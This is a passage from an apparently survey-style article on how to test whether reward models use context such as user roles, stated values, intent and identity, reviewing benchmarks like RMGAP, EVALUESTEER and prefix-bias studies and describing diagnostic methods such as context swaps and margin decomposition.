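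Each response has a request tailored to it, which names an audience or asks for a kind of answer. Each request also has two paraphrases, so an item has 12 prompts. For mathematics and code, Zhou and Li also checked that the answers were correct, so that an error in one response wouldn't decide the comparison.

A context-blind model ranks the four responses in the same order under all four requests. If that order is A, B, C, D, it always picks A, which is right for one request, so its best-of-four accuracy is 25%. Each request also gives three pairwise comparisons, between the response that suits it and each of the others. The model gets all three right when A is the correct response, two when B is, one when C is and none when D is, so its pairwise accuracy is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Any other fixed order gives the same scores.

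Zhou and Li also measured ranking consistency, the share of cases in which a model ranks all four responses in the same order for a request and both its paraphrases. The table compares some of their 24 model configurations with two reference points.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-blind model | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Random scores | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |
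| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging each as good or not | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each separately | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |

The highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%, came from a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters. The highest best-of-four accuracy, 49.27%, came from a language model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all the responses together. Both results are well above those of a context-blind model. But even the best model on the best-of-four test picked the wrong response for about half of the requests, which matters for best-of-N sampling because only the top response is kept.

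Consistency has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that ignores context is perfectly consistent. The two models trained with DPO had consistencies of 56% to 59%, about as high as those of the best scalar models, but were accurate on only 54% to 55% of pairs. They adapted little to what each request asked for.

The measure is also strict, since swapping two middle-ranked responses counts as a failure. Zhou and Li shuffled the responses before presenting them to the models that ranked all four together, so some of the inconsistency may come from position rather than wording.

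Some of the lower scores reflect the scoring method more than the models' preferences. Models that rated each response separately gave whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the benchmark counts a tie as wrong. Scored this way, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 30.0% on pairs and 9.6% on best-of-four, far below a context-blind model that never ties, but this doesn't mean it preferred the wrong style.

RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.0% and 25.2%, as if it ignored the request. However, no model's consistency was above 60.4%, so its rankings did change between paraphrases, but not in a useful direction. The same model, which Pitis and colleagues call Mistral RM, reached 74.9% on their scenarios. The difference might come from the items or from a fault such as a wrong input format. Such a fault could also explain why one of the eight scalar models had a consistency of only 0.6%, close to that of random scores, while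 the other seven were between 49% and 60%.

Performance also varied by subject. The Skywork model was right on 73% of pairs in chat and safety, 68% in writing and 66% in reasoning. Zhou and Li suggest that mathematical derivations and code explanations leave less room for differences in style, which makes the responses harder to tell apart.

Language models wrote both the requests and the responses, and the five dimensions leave out culture and the user's background. In the manual checks, people inspected the examples instead of choosing between responses blind, so it is unclear how far above 70% a careful person could score.

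### The user's stated purpose

Reward models can sharply reverse their preferences when the context signals harmful intent. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 harmless-looking requests, each with a benign and a malicious motivation. For example, a user asking for classic jokes is either a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or someone who wants jokes that could offensively target certain people. Six people checked the motivations, and the researchers kept a request only if at least five agreed.

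GPT-4o wrote five responses to each request: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of something related, a vague partial answer and a full answer. Five reward models and a GPT-4o judge then scored the same responses with no motivation stated for the request, with a benign one and with a malicious one. Full and partial answers scored higher when the motivation was benign, while the two kinds of refusal scored higher when it was malicious. A prompt offset can't explain this change in ranking, because it would shift the scores of all five responses equally.

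The reversal was less reliable for requests that looked harmful but could be acceptable in context. On 440 such requests from another dataset, CASE-Bench, two of the reward models ranked the full answer first whatever the motivation, while the others ranked it lower.

This swap changes the user's purpose rather than their profession, although the benign joke-collector has an occupation. Developers often train models to refuse harmful requests, so reward models may have learned to recognize malicious intent without learning much about what a humorist needs. In a separate experiment in the same study, 480 people acted out the same kinds of motivation and preferred full answers even when their assigned motivation was malicious. The reason to favor a refusal is therefore safety, and a tester who used the users' ratings as labels would have predicted no reversal.

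### Role-play without a swap

A benchmark can put a role in every prompt without testing whether reward models use it. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on role-playing dialogue. Each item has a system prompt that assigns a character, such as Harry Potter, and two replies to the same conversation. Three annotators with at least a master's degree in language processing compared the replies on seven aspects of role-play, including storytelling, safety and fidelity to the character. The researchers kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better in at least one aspect and no worse in the others.

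Ding and colleagues tested 17 open models. The best averaged 70.6%, and three scored close to or below 50%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the strongest scalar model on RMGAP, averaged 70.1%. On fidelity to the character, the open models ranged from 39.4% to 70.4%. RoleRM, which they trained on role-play rankings and other preference data, scored 88.3% overall and 80.3% on fidelity.

A model can have low accuracy here even if it took the role into account. For example, if the annotators prefer a tense, vivid reply from Harry Potter to a flat one and a reward model prefers the flat one, the model may have ignored the character description. Or it may have read the description correctly but judged the dialogue poorly, or misjudged what the annotators would find engaging. Because every item has only one context, the accuracy doesn't show which of these happened.

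High accuracy doesn't show that a model used the role either, because a reply that is more vivid and otherwise no worse may be better for many characters. RoleRM may have learned what makes good role-play in general, since its training data came partly from the same collections as the benchmark, though from separate examples. A tester could check this by scoring the same two replies with a second character in the system prompt, chosen so that the previously worse reply fits better.

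The fidelity test is also small. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 71 pairs. At that size, the 95% confidence interval around a score of 67.6% extends about 11 points in each direction, so a difference of a few points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

### How far "insensitive to system prompts" is accurate

A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the system prompt would get about 50% of reversal items right. UltraRM got 65.5% right, so the text of the system prompt does affect its scores, at least in the format that Pitis and colleagues used, but it still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

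An average of a also limits the joint accuracy to between 2a − 1 and a. For the first three rows below, this range assumes that the contexts the researchers scored were typical of both halves of each pair.

| What changes | Model | Average accuracy | Possible joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated criterion | UltraRM | 87.6% | 75% to 88% |
| Scenario | UltraRM | 77.3% | 55% to 77% |
| System prompt | UltraRM | 65.5% | 31% to 66% |
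| Request written for a style or reader | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 40% to 70% |

With system prompts, UltraRM must have correctly reversed its ranking on at least 31% of pairs and failed under at least one system prompt on at least 34%, so "partly sensitive" is more accurate than "insensitive." Sensitivity also seems to depend on the kind of context, since models did better with criteria than with scenarios. The score for system prompts was lower still, but it comes from a different dataset with less certain labels, so it can't show that system prompts are harder in themselves.

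UltraRM and the other models in the first of these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to current models. RMGAP includes models from 2025, and even the best-scoring models still make many errors. However, it changes the request instead of the system prompt.

Newer tests with fixed responses have mostly varied context other than roles. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) changes the user's profile, and *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) changes the preferences in the user's history. *PairPref* (2026) is closer in design to a test of roles, although it tests assistants rather than reward models. It keeps the user's preference and request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one case and not in the other. The assistant chooses from the same four replies in both situations and passes only if it chooses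 correctly in both.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a profession the way replacing "pharmacist" with "patient" would. Some RPR scenarios do mention professions. One describes a marketing manager at a technology startup who is preparing a product launch and wants to position the company as a leader in its industry. A reward model could choose the right response from that goal alone, even if it had learned nothing about what marketing managers need.

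## Tests with stated identity and personal history

A user's profession often helps to predict which answer will serve them, while their age, sex or religion usually helps less and for many requests should make no difference. Testers who change the user's stated identity therefore need to predict a change in scores for some requests and no change for others. A change in scores is hard to judge until the tester has decided whether the identity matters to the request.

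### Naming a demographic group

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether naming a demographic group moves a reward model's preferences toward that group's opinions. The questions came from OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, together with the answers that people in each group gave. Seven open reward models scored every possible answer to each question, and Elle turned the scores into probabilities:

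P(answer) = e^(score of the answer) / sum of e^(score) over all answers to the question

A prompt offset cancels here because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so any change in these probabilities comes from a change in the margins between answers.

The next step was to score how closely the model's probabilities matched the group's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the answers have an order, such as from "very good" to "very bad," the score depends on how far probability has to move to make the two sets match. Suppose a model gives four ordered answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the group's figures are 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Moving 10% from the first answer to the last, three steps away, makes them match, so the distance is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The largest possible distance is 3, so the agreement is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

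Elle stated the identity in three ways:

- BIO gives a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female."
- PORTRAY tells the model to answer as if it belonged to the group.
- QA asks a survey question about the attribute and supplies the answer, as in "What sex were you assigned at birth? Female."

The identities covered 12 attributes, including age, income, religion and political party. All three methods describe the person answering the survey, not someone who will read the answer, so they resemble prompts like "You are a tutor" more than "The user is a pharmacist."

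Stating an identity had effect sizes of 0.086 for BIO, 0.148 for PORTRAY and 0.064 for QA, all with p-values below 0.001. But in most cases, a model matched the named group better when the prompt left the identity out. Elle writes that steering had almost no statistically significant effects, which conflicts with the p-values. "Almost no useful effects" would fit the numbers better.

### Significant but too small to steer

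The p-values come from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the changes in agreement by size, then compares the total rank of the increases with the total rank of the decreases. The effect size is the test's z-score divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. Elle's published statistics fit about 3,450 comparisons for each method, which is what seven models and 493 questions would give. For QA, then,

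z = 0.064 × √3,450 ≈ 3.8

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0002. With only 100 comparisons, the same effect would give a z-score of 0.64 and a p-value of about 0.5. More comparisons make it easier to tell that an effect isn't zero, but they don't make it any larger. In the QA test, changes in the stronger direction account for about 54% of the total rank, where no effect would give 50%. For PORTRAY, the figure is about 59%. The test is also two-tailed, so a low p-value doesn't mean that the change went toward the named group.

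A test with thousands of comparisons can therefore detect changes in margin that are too small to alter any ranking.

In a second experiment, Elle used StereoSet, which pairs a context with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. Adding an identity made two of the five models tested more likely to reward the stereotyped text and one less likely. The other two changed only slightly. Adding identities to make a reward model more representative could therefore increase stereotyping in one model and reduce it in another.

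These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently. The inputs were also unusual for models trained on chat responses, which may have little basis for comparing "A very good thing" with "A somewhat good thing." Elle checked the effect of the prompt's format on only one survey question.

It is not clear that a reward model's preferences should shift much when a user's group identity is stated. Many Republicans disagree with the typical Republican answer to a given survey question, and a reward model that ignores the label "Republican" may serve them better than one that favors the typical answer.

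### Stating the user's values and style

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, removed most of this doubt by giving the reward model the user's own values. They took 18 value profiles from real respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. A full value profile has about 200 statements, such as "God is not important in my life." They combined the value profiles with 16 style profiles, each stating whether the user likes answers long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold.

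The test has 24 questions, including "Should I believe in God?" For each one, GPT-4o wrote two answers that lean toward opposite values, then rewrote them in contrasting styles. Each combination of user, question and style dimension gives six pairs of answers:

288 users × 24 questions × 4 style dimensions × 6 pairs = 165,888 pairs

The answers differ in values in four of the six pairs, and in two of those four they also differ in style. In the other two pairs, the answers differ only in style. The test keeps the answers fixed and changes the profile, so it is a context swap, but it swaps a user's stated preferences rather than a role.

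Ghate and colleagues tested four language models as judges and two trained Skywork reward models. The best judge's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to just under 75% with the full profile of values and style preferences. The trained reward models improved less, from about 45% to at most 63%. The one built on Qwen3 reached about 52% with the values alone, 60% with the style preferences alone and 63% with both.

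The scores below 50% without a profile seem to have occurred because the models' default preferences conflicted with the 18 value profiles more often than they matched. A context-blind model scores 50% only if each answer is correct for half of the users, and the profiles probably weren't balanced in this way on every question. Without a profile, the models tended to favor secular values, and most also favored long, formal answers.

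When the prompt contained only the facts relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is high by design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations that GPT-4.1 got right under this condition. Still, it shows that a strong judge can solve the items, which suggests that such judges lose accuracy with the full profile because they have to find a few relevant statements among 200. It is less informative about the Skywork models, which might fail even with a short profile.

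Two of the four language models used as judges did better when asked to reason step by step before choosing. In one example, without this step, GPT-4.1 Mini chose an answer that affirmed faith for a user who had said God was not important to them. When it reasoned first, it identified that statement as relevant and chose the other answer.

The researchers also tested cases where one answer matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, without telling the models which mattered more. All six models chose the answer with the matching style more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. The gap was widest, at 46.6 points, for the Skywork model built on Qwen3. The models might have missed the relevant value statement among the 200 provided, so the researchers repeated the test with four statements of each kind, at least one of them relevant to the question. The models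 still favored the answer with the matching style.

A preference for warm or short answers is probably easier for a reward model to apply than a stance, because warmth and length are visible in the wording, while a stance has to be inferred. Roles may also be easier to apply when they mainly affect style. The technical and plain answers to the drug question differ mostly in style, so a model could rank them correctly for a pharmacist and a patient but do worse when two roles call for different advice.

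### Reversing a user's past choices

Most users never write down their values, but a personalized reward model can instead receive some of the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt, with the answers labeled "chosen" and "rejected". *Using Context Is Not Enough* tested whether such models use those labels by swapping them in selected past comparisons, leaving the answers unchanged, and having the model judge the same new pair of answers again.

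The reversed labels describe a user with the opposite taste, so many of the model's predictions should change. On average, only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed. Even a model that used the labels perfectly might keep some predictions, since the researchers reversed selected comparisons and some past choices may have no bearing on a new question. But if the labels had much influence, it would be hard to explain why the other 86% stayed the same.

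The models did use the history. On the UF-P-2 dataset, including it raised training accuracy from 48.44% to 97.06% for a model built on Qwen, and from 49.55% to 99.81% for one built on Llama. These accuracies measure how much the history helped the models fit the training data, not how well they would judge new comparisons.

The paper suggests that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. For example, if the users who like short answers mostly ask about programming in the training set, and those who like long answers mostly ask about history, a model could learn to favor short answers whenever the past questions concern programming. It would fit the training data well without using the labels, so reversing the labels wouldn't change its predictions. Rewording the prompt to draw attention to the labels didn't help.

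The researchers then built a model that uses the labels more directly. Before it scores anything for a user, it adjusts a small set of weights W for each past comparison:

W_new = W_old + η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

Here k_chosen and k_rejected are the network's internal representations of the two answers, v is a direction linked to higher reward, and η sets the step size. Swapping the labels swaps the two k terms, which reverses the sign of the adjustment. The new method improved accuracy by up to 5.85 percentage points over the best existing methods.

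A model's predictions can therefore depend on a context without depending on its meaning. Removing the history would have changed many predictions, and a tester who ran only that test might have concluded that the predictions reflected the user's taste. The reversal is more informative because it changes the meaning while keeping nearly all the text. The paired contexts in the drug item work the same way, using the same words in a different order.

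### Race and gender in otherwise identical prompts

The best evidence on invariance items comes from Demir and colleagues, who wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is black or white, or female or male. They tested a reward model on the 1,737 pairs where they judged that the difference should not affect the answer. A small language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each response under both prompts in the pair. They excluded from the analysis responses with words such as "she" that would need to change with the prompt, so the scored text was identical under both prompts.

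The score was higher under the white prompt in 69.0% of the race comparisons and higher under the male prompt in 73.8% of the gender comparisons. Replacing the black prompt with the white one raised scores by an average of 0.331 points for responses sampled under white prompts and 0.153 points for those sampled under black prompts.

These two gains can be split into a shared part, d, and an own-prompt part, h. A response written for the white prompt gains d from the swap, plus h for returning to its own prompt. A response written for the black prompt also gains d, but loses h for leaving its own prompt:

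d + h = 0.331
d − h = 0.153

Adding the equations and halving gives d = 0.242. Subtracting and halving gives h = 0.089. The same calculation works for gender:

| Swap | Gain if written for the white or male prompt | Gain if written for the black or female prompt | Shared part | Own-prompt part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black to white | 0.331 | 0.153 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| Female to male | 0.379 | 0.088 | 0.234 | 0.146 |

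Demir and colleagues call the shared part a constant preference for white and male prompts. It may be only a prompt offset, which training on comparisons doesn't constrain. This is an inference from how reward models learn, and the experiment doesn't test it. Even an offset could do harm if a developer filtered training data by raw score, because the filter would favor responses to prompts about white people and men.

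An offset adds the same amount to both kinds of response, so it can't produce the own-prompt part, assuming both kinds come from the same prompt pairs in about the same proportions. The difference between the two gains, 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178, is an average interaction contrast, which should be zero when race is irrelevant. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the odds in favor of a response written for the white prompt over one written for the black prompt are about 1.2 times as high under the white prompt as under the black one. For gender, the contrast is 0.291 and the odds are about 1.3 times as high.

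These effects are modest, and race and gender may not be their only cause. A response written for one prompt may fit that prompt's exact wording slightly better than it fits a near-copy's, whichever detail was changed. A tester could check this by repeating the procedure with an edit that should not matter, such as replacing Leeds with Bristol. If the own-prompt part were also about 0.09 with that edit, the result for race would be little evidence that race itself had an effect.

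### Large shifts in a single response

Some much larger identity effects are harder to interpret. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* tested three reward models on answers to 127 questions, which GPT-4o wrote without any information about the user. Each reward model scored every answer under seven user-profile conditions. The profile changed the scores by more than one standard deviation and accounted for 7% to 30% of their variance. The direction of the change also differed between models. For a distressed and vulnerable user, one model gave the answers its highest scores and another gave them its lowest.

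The paper concludes that the reward models react to user labels in arbitrary ways. But the test scored only one answer per question, so it measured how labels shifted raw scores, not how they changed the margin between answers. Label-dependent offsets that differ from model to model could produce the same pattern, including shifts in opposite directions, even if each model ranked any two answers the same way for all users. Scoring a second answer to each question would have distinguished these possibilities.

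The paper also assumes that a response should get the same score whoever the user is. This is too strong as a general rule, because the correct reversal between the pharmacist and the patient would count as a fault, and a distressed user may well need a different answer from a calm one.

### Identity statements inside the response

*Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) places the identity in the response instead of the prompt. The researchers put a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." at the start of a response. They then measured how often a reward model preferred the response with one prefix to the same response with another prefix or none. A model that ignored the prefixes would choose each version half the time.

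One reward model, built on Llama 2 and trained on comments from a legal advice forum on Reddit, scored an answer higher when it began with "I am a woman." than when it had no prefix in 98.8% of cases. It scored "I am a woman." higher than "I am a man." in about 90% of cases. The prefix could also outweigh the quality of the answer. The model normally ranked 79% of pairs correctly, but its accuracy fell by 18 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am a woman."

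The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit comments, where upvotes determine which comment counts as better, generally preferred "woman" to "man" and "black" to "white," and ranked having no prefix last. Models trained on Anthropic's data, where a machine wrote the responses, mostly preferred no prefix and preferred "white" to "black." The underlying language models had differed widely in their preferences before this training, but those trained on similar data ended up with similar preferences, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the data.

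Both versions in this comparison answer the same prompt, so a prompt offset can't explain the result, as it could with a raw shift. But the test isn't a context swap, because the response changes. "I am a woman." at the start of a response describes whoever is giving the advice, so a preference for it doesn't mean the model favors women who ask for advice. On Reddit, a comment that mentions the writer's own experience may earn more upvotes, but the same words from an AI system would be false. The test would become a context swap if the tester put the statement in the user's message and checked whether the margin between two ordinary answers changed.

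Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias fairly easily. They added copies of each training pair with random prefixes on the two answers and kept the original label, so the prefix no longer helped predict the better answer. The retrained models were much less affected by prefixes and ranked ordinary pairs about as accurately as before. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though less than training with gender prefixes did.

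### Deciding whether an identity matters

Whether a change in ranking is a success or a failure depends on whether the identity was relevant to the request. Demir and colleagues made that decision separately for each of their 2,582 prompt pairs, using three labels:

| Label | What a good answer should do | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Give the same advice, with the same depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | 1,737 |
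| Dependent | Use the identity, because a correct answer has to differ | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 |
| Agnostic | Either use the identity or leave it out | Advice before a blind date | 466 |

A pair is dependent if one version is factually impossible, if the two answers must list different people, if the identity changes a health or risk assessment, or if the request concerns a resource that differs between groups. The labeling policy, developed with domain experts, requires a dependent label to cite the specific content that should differ, which is a useful rule for anyone writing test items. For example, a label can cite a difference in disease risk, but not a vague feeling that women might want a different answer.

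Even among the 1,144 pairs based on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, only 87 (about 8%) counted as dependent. The share is low partly because the policy treats positively framed requests as invariant by default. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, applied the policy to each pair.

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these labels rest on debatable judgments about when an identity should matter. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the evaluation rubrics or dataset splits, to avoid presenting their judgments as ground truth. Testers have to make such judgments, but they can publish them with the results so that readers who disagree with a label can exclude that item.

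The labels are easy to turn into a context-swap test. Invariant pairs become invariance items, and dependent pairs become items where the preference is predicted to reverse or its margin to change. Agnostic pairs have no right answer, so the tester can report how the model behaves on them but shouldn't count them as passes or failures.

The same reasoning applies to professions. For the drug question, it is easy to name what should differ between the answer to the pharmacist and the answer to the patient. For a pancake recipe, nothing should differ, so the same swap of roles would make an invariance item.

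## Finding out why a model failed

Suppose a reward model scores two replies to a request for help with an equation, a hint and a full solution. It ranks the full solution first whether the context describes a tutor or an engineer's assistant, so it gets the tutor half of the test item wrong. The cause could be the tester's script, the model's training or the item itself, and each would need a different fix.

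### Five explanations for the same failure

The role text may never have reached the model, because the template dropped it or the software cut it off. The tester can check this by printing the final input. If every score is identical to the last digit under both roles, the two inputs were probably the same string, since almost any change to the text moves the scores slightly. If the text is present but in an unusual place, moving it to the user's turn may improve the ranking.

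The model may also rank the replies without using the context. The generic-prompt control tests this by removing both the role and the request. If the full solution still leads by the same margin, the context was not needed to produce that ranking. The tester then restores the request and states the criterion explicitly: "Prefer answers that leave the last step to the user." If the margin still barely changes, the model is probably relying on the replies alone.

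Or the model may use context but not have learned what a tutor should do. If so, the label "You are a tutor" has little effect by itself, but stating the criterion makes the model rank the hint above the full solution. The tester can also check this knowledge separately by asking whether a tutor should give a student a hint or the full solution, and having the model score two one-sentence answers of equal length. If it scores the correct answer higher but still ranks the full solution above the hint, a lack of knowledge about tutoring is a less likely cause.

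The model may have learned what tutors do but give more weight to a general preference, such as one for long or complete answers. Suppose the hint's score minus the solution's score is −0.4 for the tutor and −1.6 for the engineer. The interaction contrast is 1.2 in the predicted direction, so the role has a large effect, but the hint still loses for the tutor. The tester now adds guiding questions to the hint and trims the solution until their lengths match. If the margins become 0.3 and −0.9, the contrast is still 1.2, but both rankings are correct. A preference for length had been lowering the hint's margin by 0.7 under both roles.

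*DynaCF* (2026) provides a useful template for this follow-up. It keeps the prompt and the rejected response fixed, rewrites the chosen response to neutralize features such as verbosity and formatting, and records how much the margin changes and whether the ranking flips. The rewrite has to preserve the content, or the change in margin will partly reflect a change in quality.

Finally, the tester's prediction may have been wrong. Some tutors give full solutions, and new judges who see the tutor's context but not the prediction may prefer that kind of answer. The tester should send these judges a sample of the items the model passed as well as the ones it failed. Checking only the failures would remove mistaken items that count against the model and keep those that count in its favor, which would inflate its accuracy.

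The table matches patterns of results to explanations.

| Bare role label | Stated criterion | Response-only scoring | Length-matched answers | New human judges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical scores under both roles | Identical scores under both criteria | Margin may change | Scores still identical under both roles | Confirm the prediction | The role text did not reach the model |
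| Same margin under both roles | Margin hardly moves | Same margin again | Same winner under both roles | Confirm the prediction | The model relies on the response alone |
| Nearly the same margin under both roles | Correct ranking | Margin may change | Still little difference between roles | Confirm the prediction | The model has not learned what the role requires |
| Margin moves the right way, but not far enough | Correct ranking, or closer to it | The wrongly preferred answer leads | Correct ranking | Confirm the prediction | A general preference outweighs the role |
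| Any pattern | Often a correct ranking | Any pattern | Any pattern | Reject the prediction | The predicted direction was wrong |

If a model ranks a pair correctly when the criterion is stated, the result fits more than one row of the table, because an explicit instruction can supply missing knowledge or overcome a general preference. The contrast under the bare label helps to separate these cases. Explicit wording doesn't always help. Many prompts in Zhou and Li's benchmark state the wanted style or audience, and the best model still ranked about 30% of pairs incorrectly.

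Length matching only detects a preference for length. If the model gives higher scores to complete answers, the hint may still score lower than the complete answer whatever its length, and the tester would have to vary completeness instead. Several causes can also combine in one model, so it is better to run the follow-up tests on all the failed items than to diagnose the model from one item.

### How much a model can do without the context

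The best-known evidence that reward models rely on the response comes from Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*. They used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, to train a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. They then deleted more and more of each conversation, starting from the beginning, and measured how often the model still picked the preferred response.

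| Context removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Removing 90% of the context tokens lowered accuracy by only 3.5 percentage points. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut and often relied mainly on the response.

The order of deletion weakens this conclusion. The remaining 10% comes from the end of the context, where the user's latest message is. In a 300-token context, that leaves 30 tokens, enough for a short question. When GPT-4o judged which parts of the longer contexts mattered for comparing the responses, a high proportion of the relevant parts were near the end. Accuracy fell by nearly twice as much between 90% and 97% deletion as over the first 90%, so the model was evidently using those last words. Still, 61.8% with only 3% of the context left is well above chance, and much of that probably comes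 from the responses.

A role in a system prompt comes at the start, where deleting text had almost no effect. If early text seldom changes which response is better in the training data, training does little to teach a model to use a role stated there.

Dou and colleagues also tested the model on Pitis and colleagues' scenario pairs. It reversed its ranking correctly on 19% of the pairs, compared with 0% for a model that ignores context and 25% for guessing independently on each scenario. Dou and colleagues' description suggests that the ranking stayed the same in the other 81%. If so, the model got one scenario right in each of those pairs, and its average accuracy was 19% + 81%/2 = 59.5%. UltraRM reached 77.3% on these scenarios, so a model trained only on HH-RLHF seems to use the scenarios much less.

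Their hand-edited examples are weaker evidence. In one, a user asks for tips on switching to a plant-based diet, and a reply about meal prepping scores 3.06. When the researchers changed the conversation so that the user asked about reducing environmental impact, the same reply scored 2.91. The small drop may reflect neglect of the context, but it is only a change in one reply's raw score. The new prompt could have raised the scores of all replies, which would hide a fall in this reply relative to a better one.

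### Why preference training permits the shortcut

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the structure of preference data. Possible responses far outnumber training examples, so a given pair usually appears with only one prompt. The training loss on that pair is the same whether the reward model bases the gap between the two scores on the prompt or only on features of the responses.

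Suppose the training set contains the technical and plain drug answers once, with a patient asking. A network can fit this example by learning either that patients need plain language or that plain language is always better. Adding the same two answers with a pharmacist asking and the label reversed would contradict the second rule. A context-blind model must give the plain answer the same margin over the technical one in both examples. Its average penalty is lowest when that margin is zero, which makes the penalty ln 2, or about 0.69, on each example. A model that uses the role can bring both penalties close to zero.

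Mao and colleagues looked for the shortcut in QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model. They took pairs of responses from two of its training datasets and replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset. The gaps between the responses' scores stayed centered around their original values. This is consistent with the model relying on the responses, although some of the gaps may have been justified, since a clear, accurate answer can deserve a higher score than a garbled one under many prompts.

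A model that can rank responses without the context may still use the context when it is available. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. A model that received only the second sentence classified 70% of examples correctly, while one that received both reached 91%.

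The researchers then chose examples that a model could solve from the second sentence alone, or from simple word patterns, and edited the first sentence to change the correct answer. For instance, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a first sentence that places her in a green field, but it became true when they changed the field to the Sahara. The model that was given both sentences got 75% to 90% right for seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% for the other. It had learned to use the context even though the training data often made this unnecessary. Response-only scoring can therefore give a tester reason to suspect that a reward model ignores the context, but the tester has to swap the context to confirm it.

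Poor response-only accuracy doesn't rule out shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a model the second sentence of a pair plus one word from the first, and it solved some examples that could not be solved from the second sentence alone. Likewise, in a role test with response-only accuracy near 50%, the model may merely be matching a word in the role context to the same word in an answer.

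### Splitting a margin into two parts

Mao and colleagues divide a reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on the prompt and the response together:

r(x, y) = r_related(x, y) + r_free(y)

Taking the difference between two responses gives the same split for the margin:

M(x) = M_related(x) + M_free

The prompt-free part of the margin, M_free, is the number that satisfies

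average over prompts of σ(M(x) − M_free) = 1/2

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. After subtracting this number from every margin, the model favors neither response on average across the prompts. A computer can find it by trial: if the average is above one half, the guess for M_free is too low, and if the average is below one half, the guess is too high.

With two role contexts of equal weight, the solution is the midpoint of the two margins. Applied to the three invented reward models for the drug question, the formula gives:

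| | Margin for the pharmacist, patient | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part for the pharmacist, patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0, 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.35 | +0.25, −0.25 |
| Model 3 | 0.6, −0.6 | 0 | +0.6, −0.6 |

The size of the prompt-related part is half the interaction contrast. The ranking reverses only if this size exceeds that of the prompt-free part. Model 2 fails because its general preference for the technical answer, 0.35, is larger than the effect of the role, 0.25. When the tester matched the lengths in the tutoring example, the prompt-free part went from −1.0 to −0.3 and the prompt-related part stayed at ±0.6, so the ranking reversed only after the lengths were matched.

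Averaging the scores over prompts would be simpler, but a few extreme scores could dominate the result. In an example by Mao and colleagues, one response scores a million under 0.1% of prompts and zero under the rest. The other scores zero under that 0.1% and one under the rest. The first response averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, although the second is better under 99.9% of prompts. The formula gives a prompt-free margin of about −1, which correctly favors the second response.

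They tested the method on two deliberately distorted versions of SHP, a public preference dataset, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In one version, the longer response was the preferred one in 80% of pairs. Under ordinary training, the prompt-free part of the reward soon scored longer responses higher. The prompt-free margin grew for pairs where the longer response was correct and fell for pairs where the shorter one was. The researchers then prioritized pairs with a small prompt-free margin, which included more of the pairs where the shorter response was correct. The average score on RewardBench rose from 50.6% to 55.8%.

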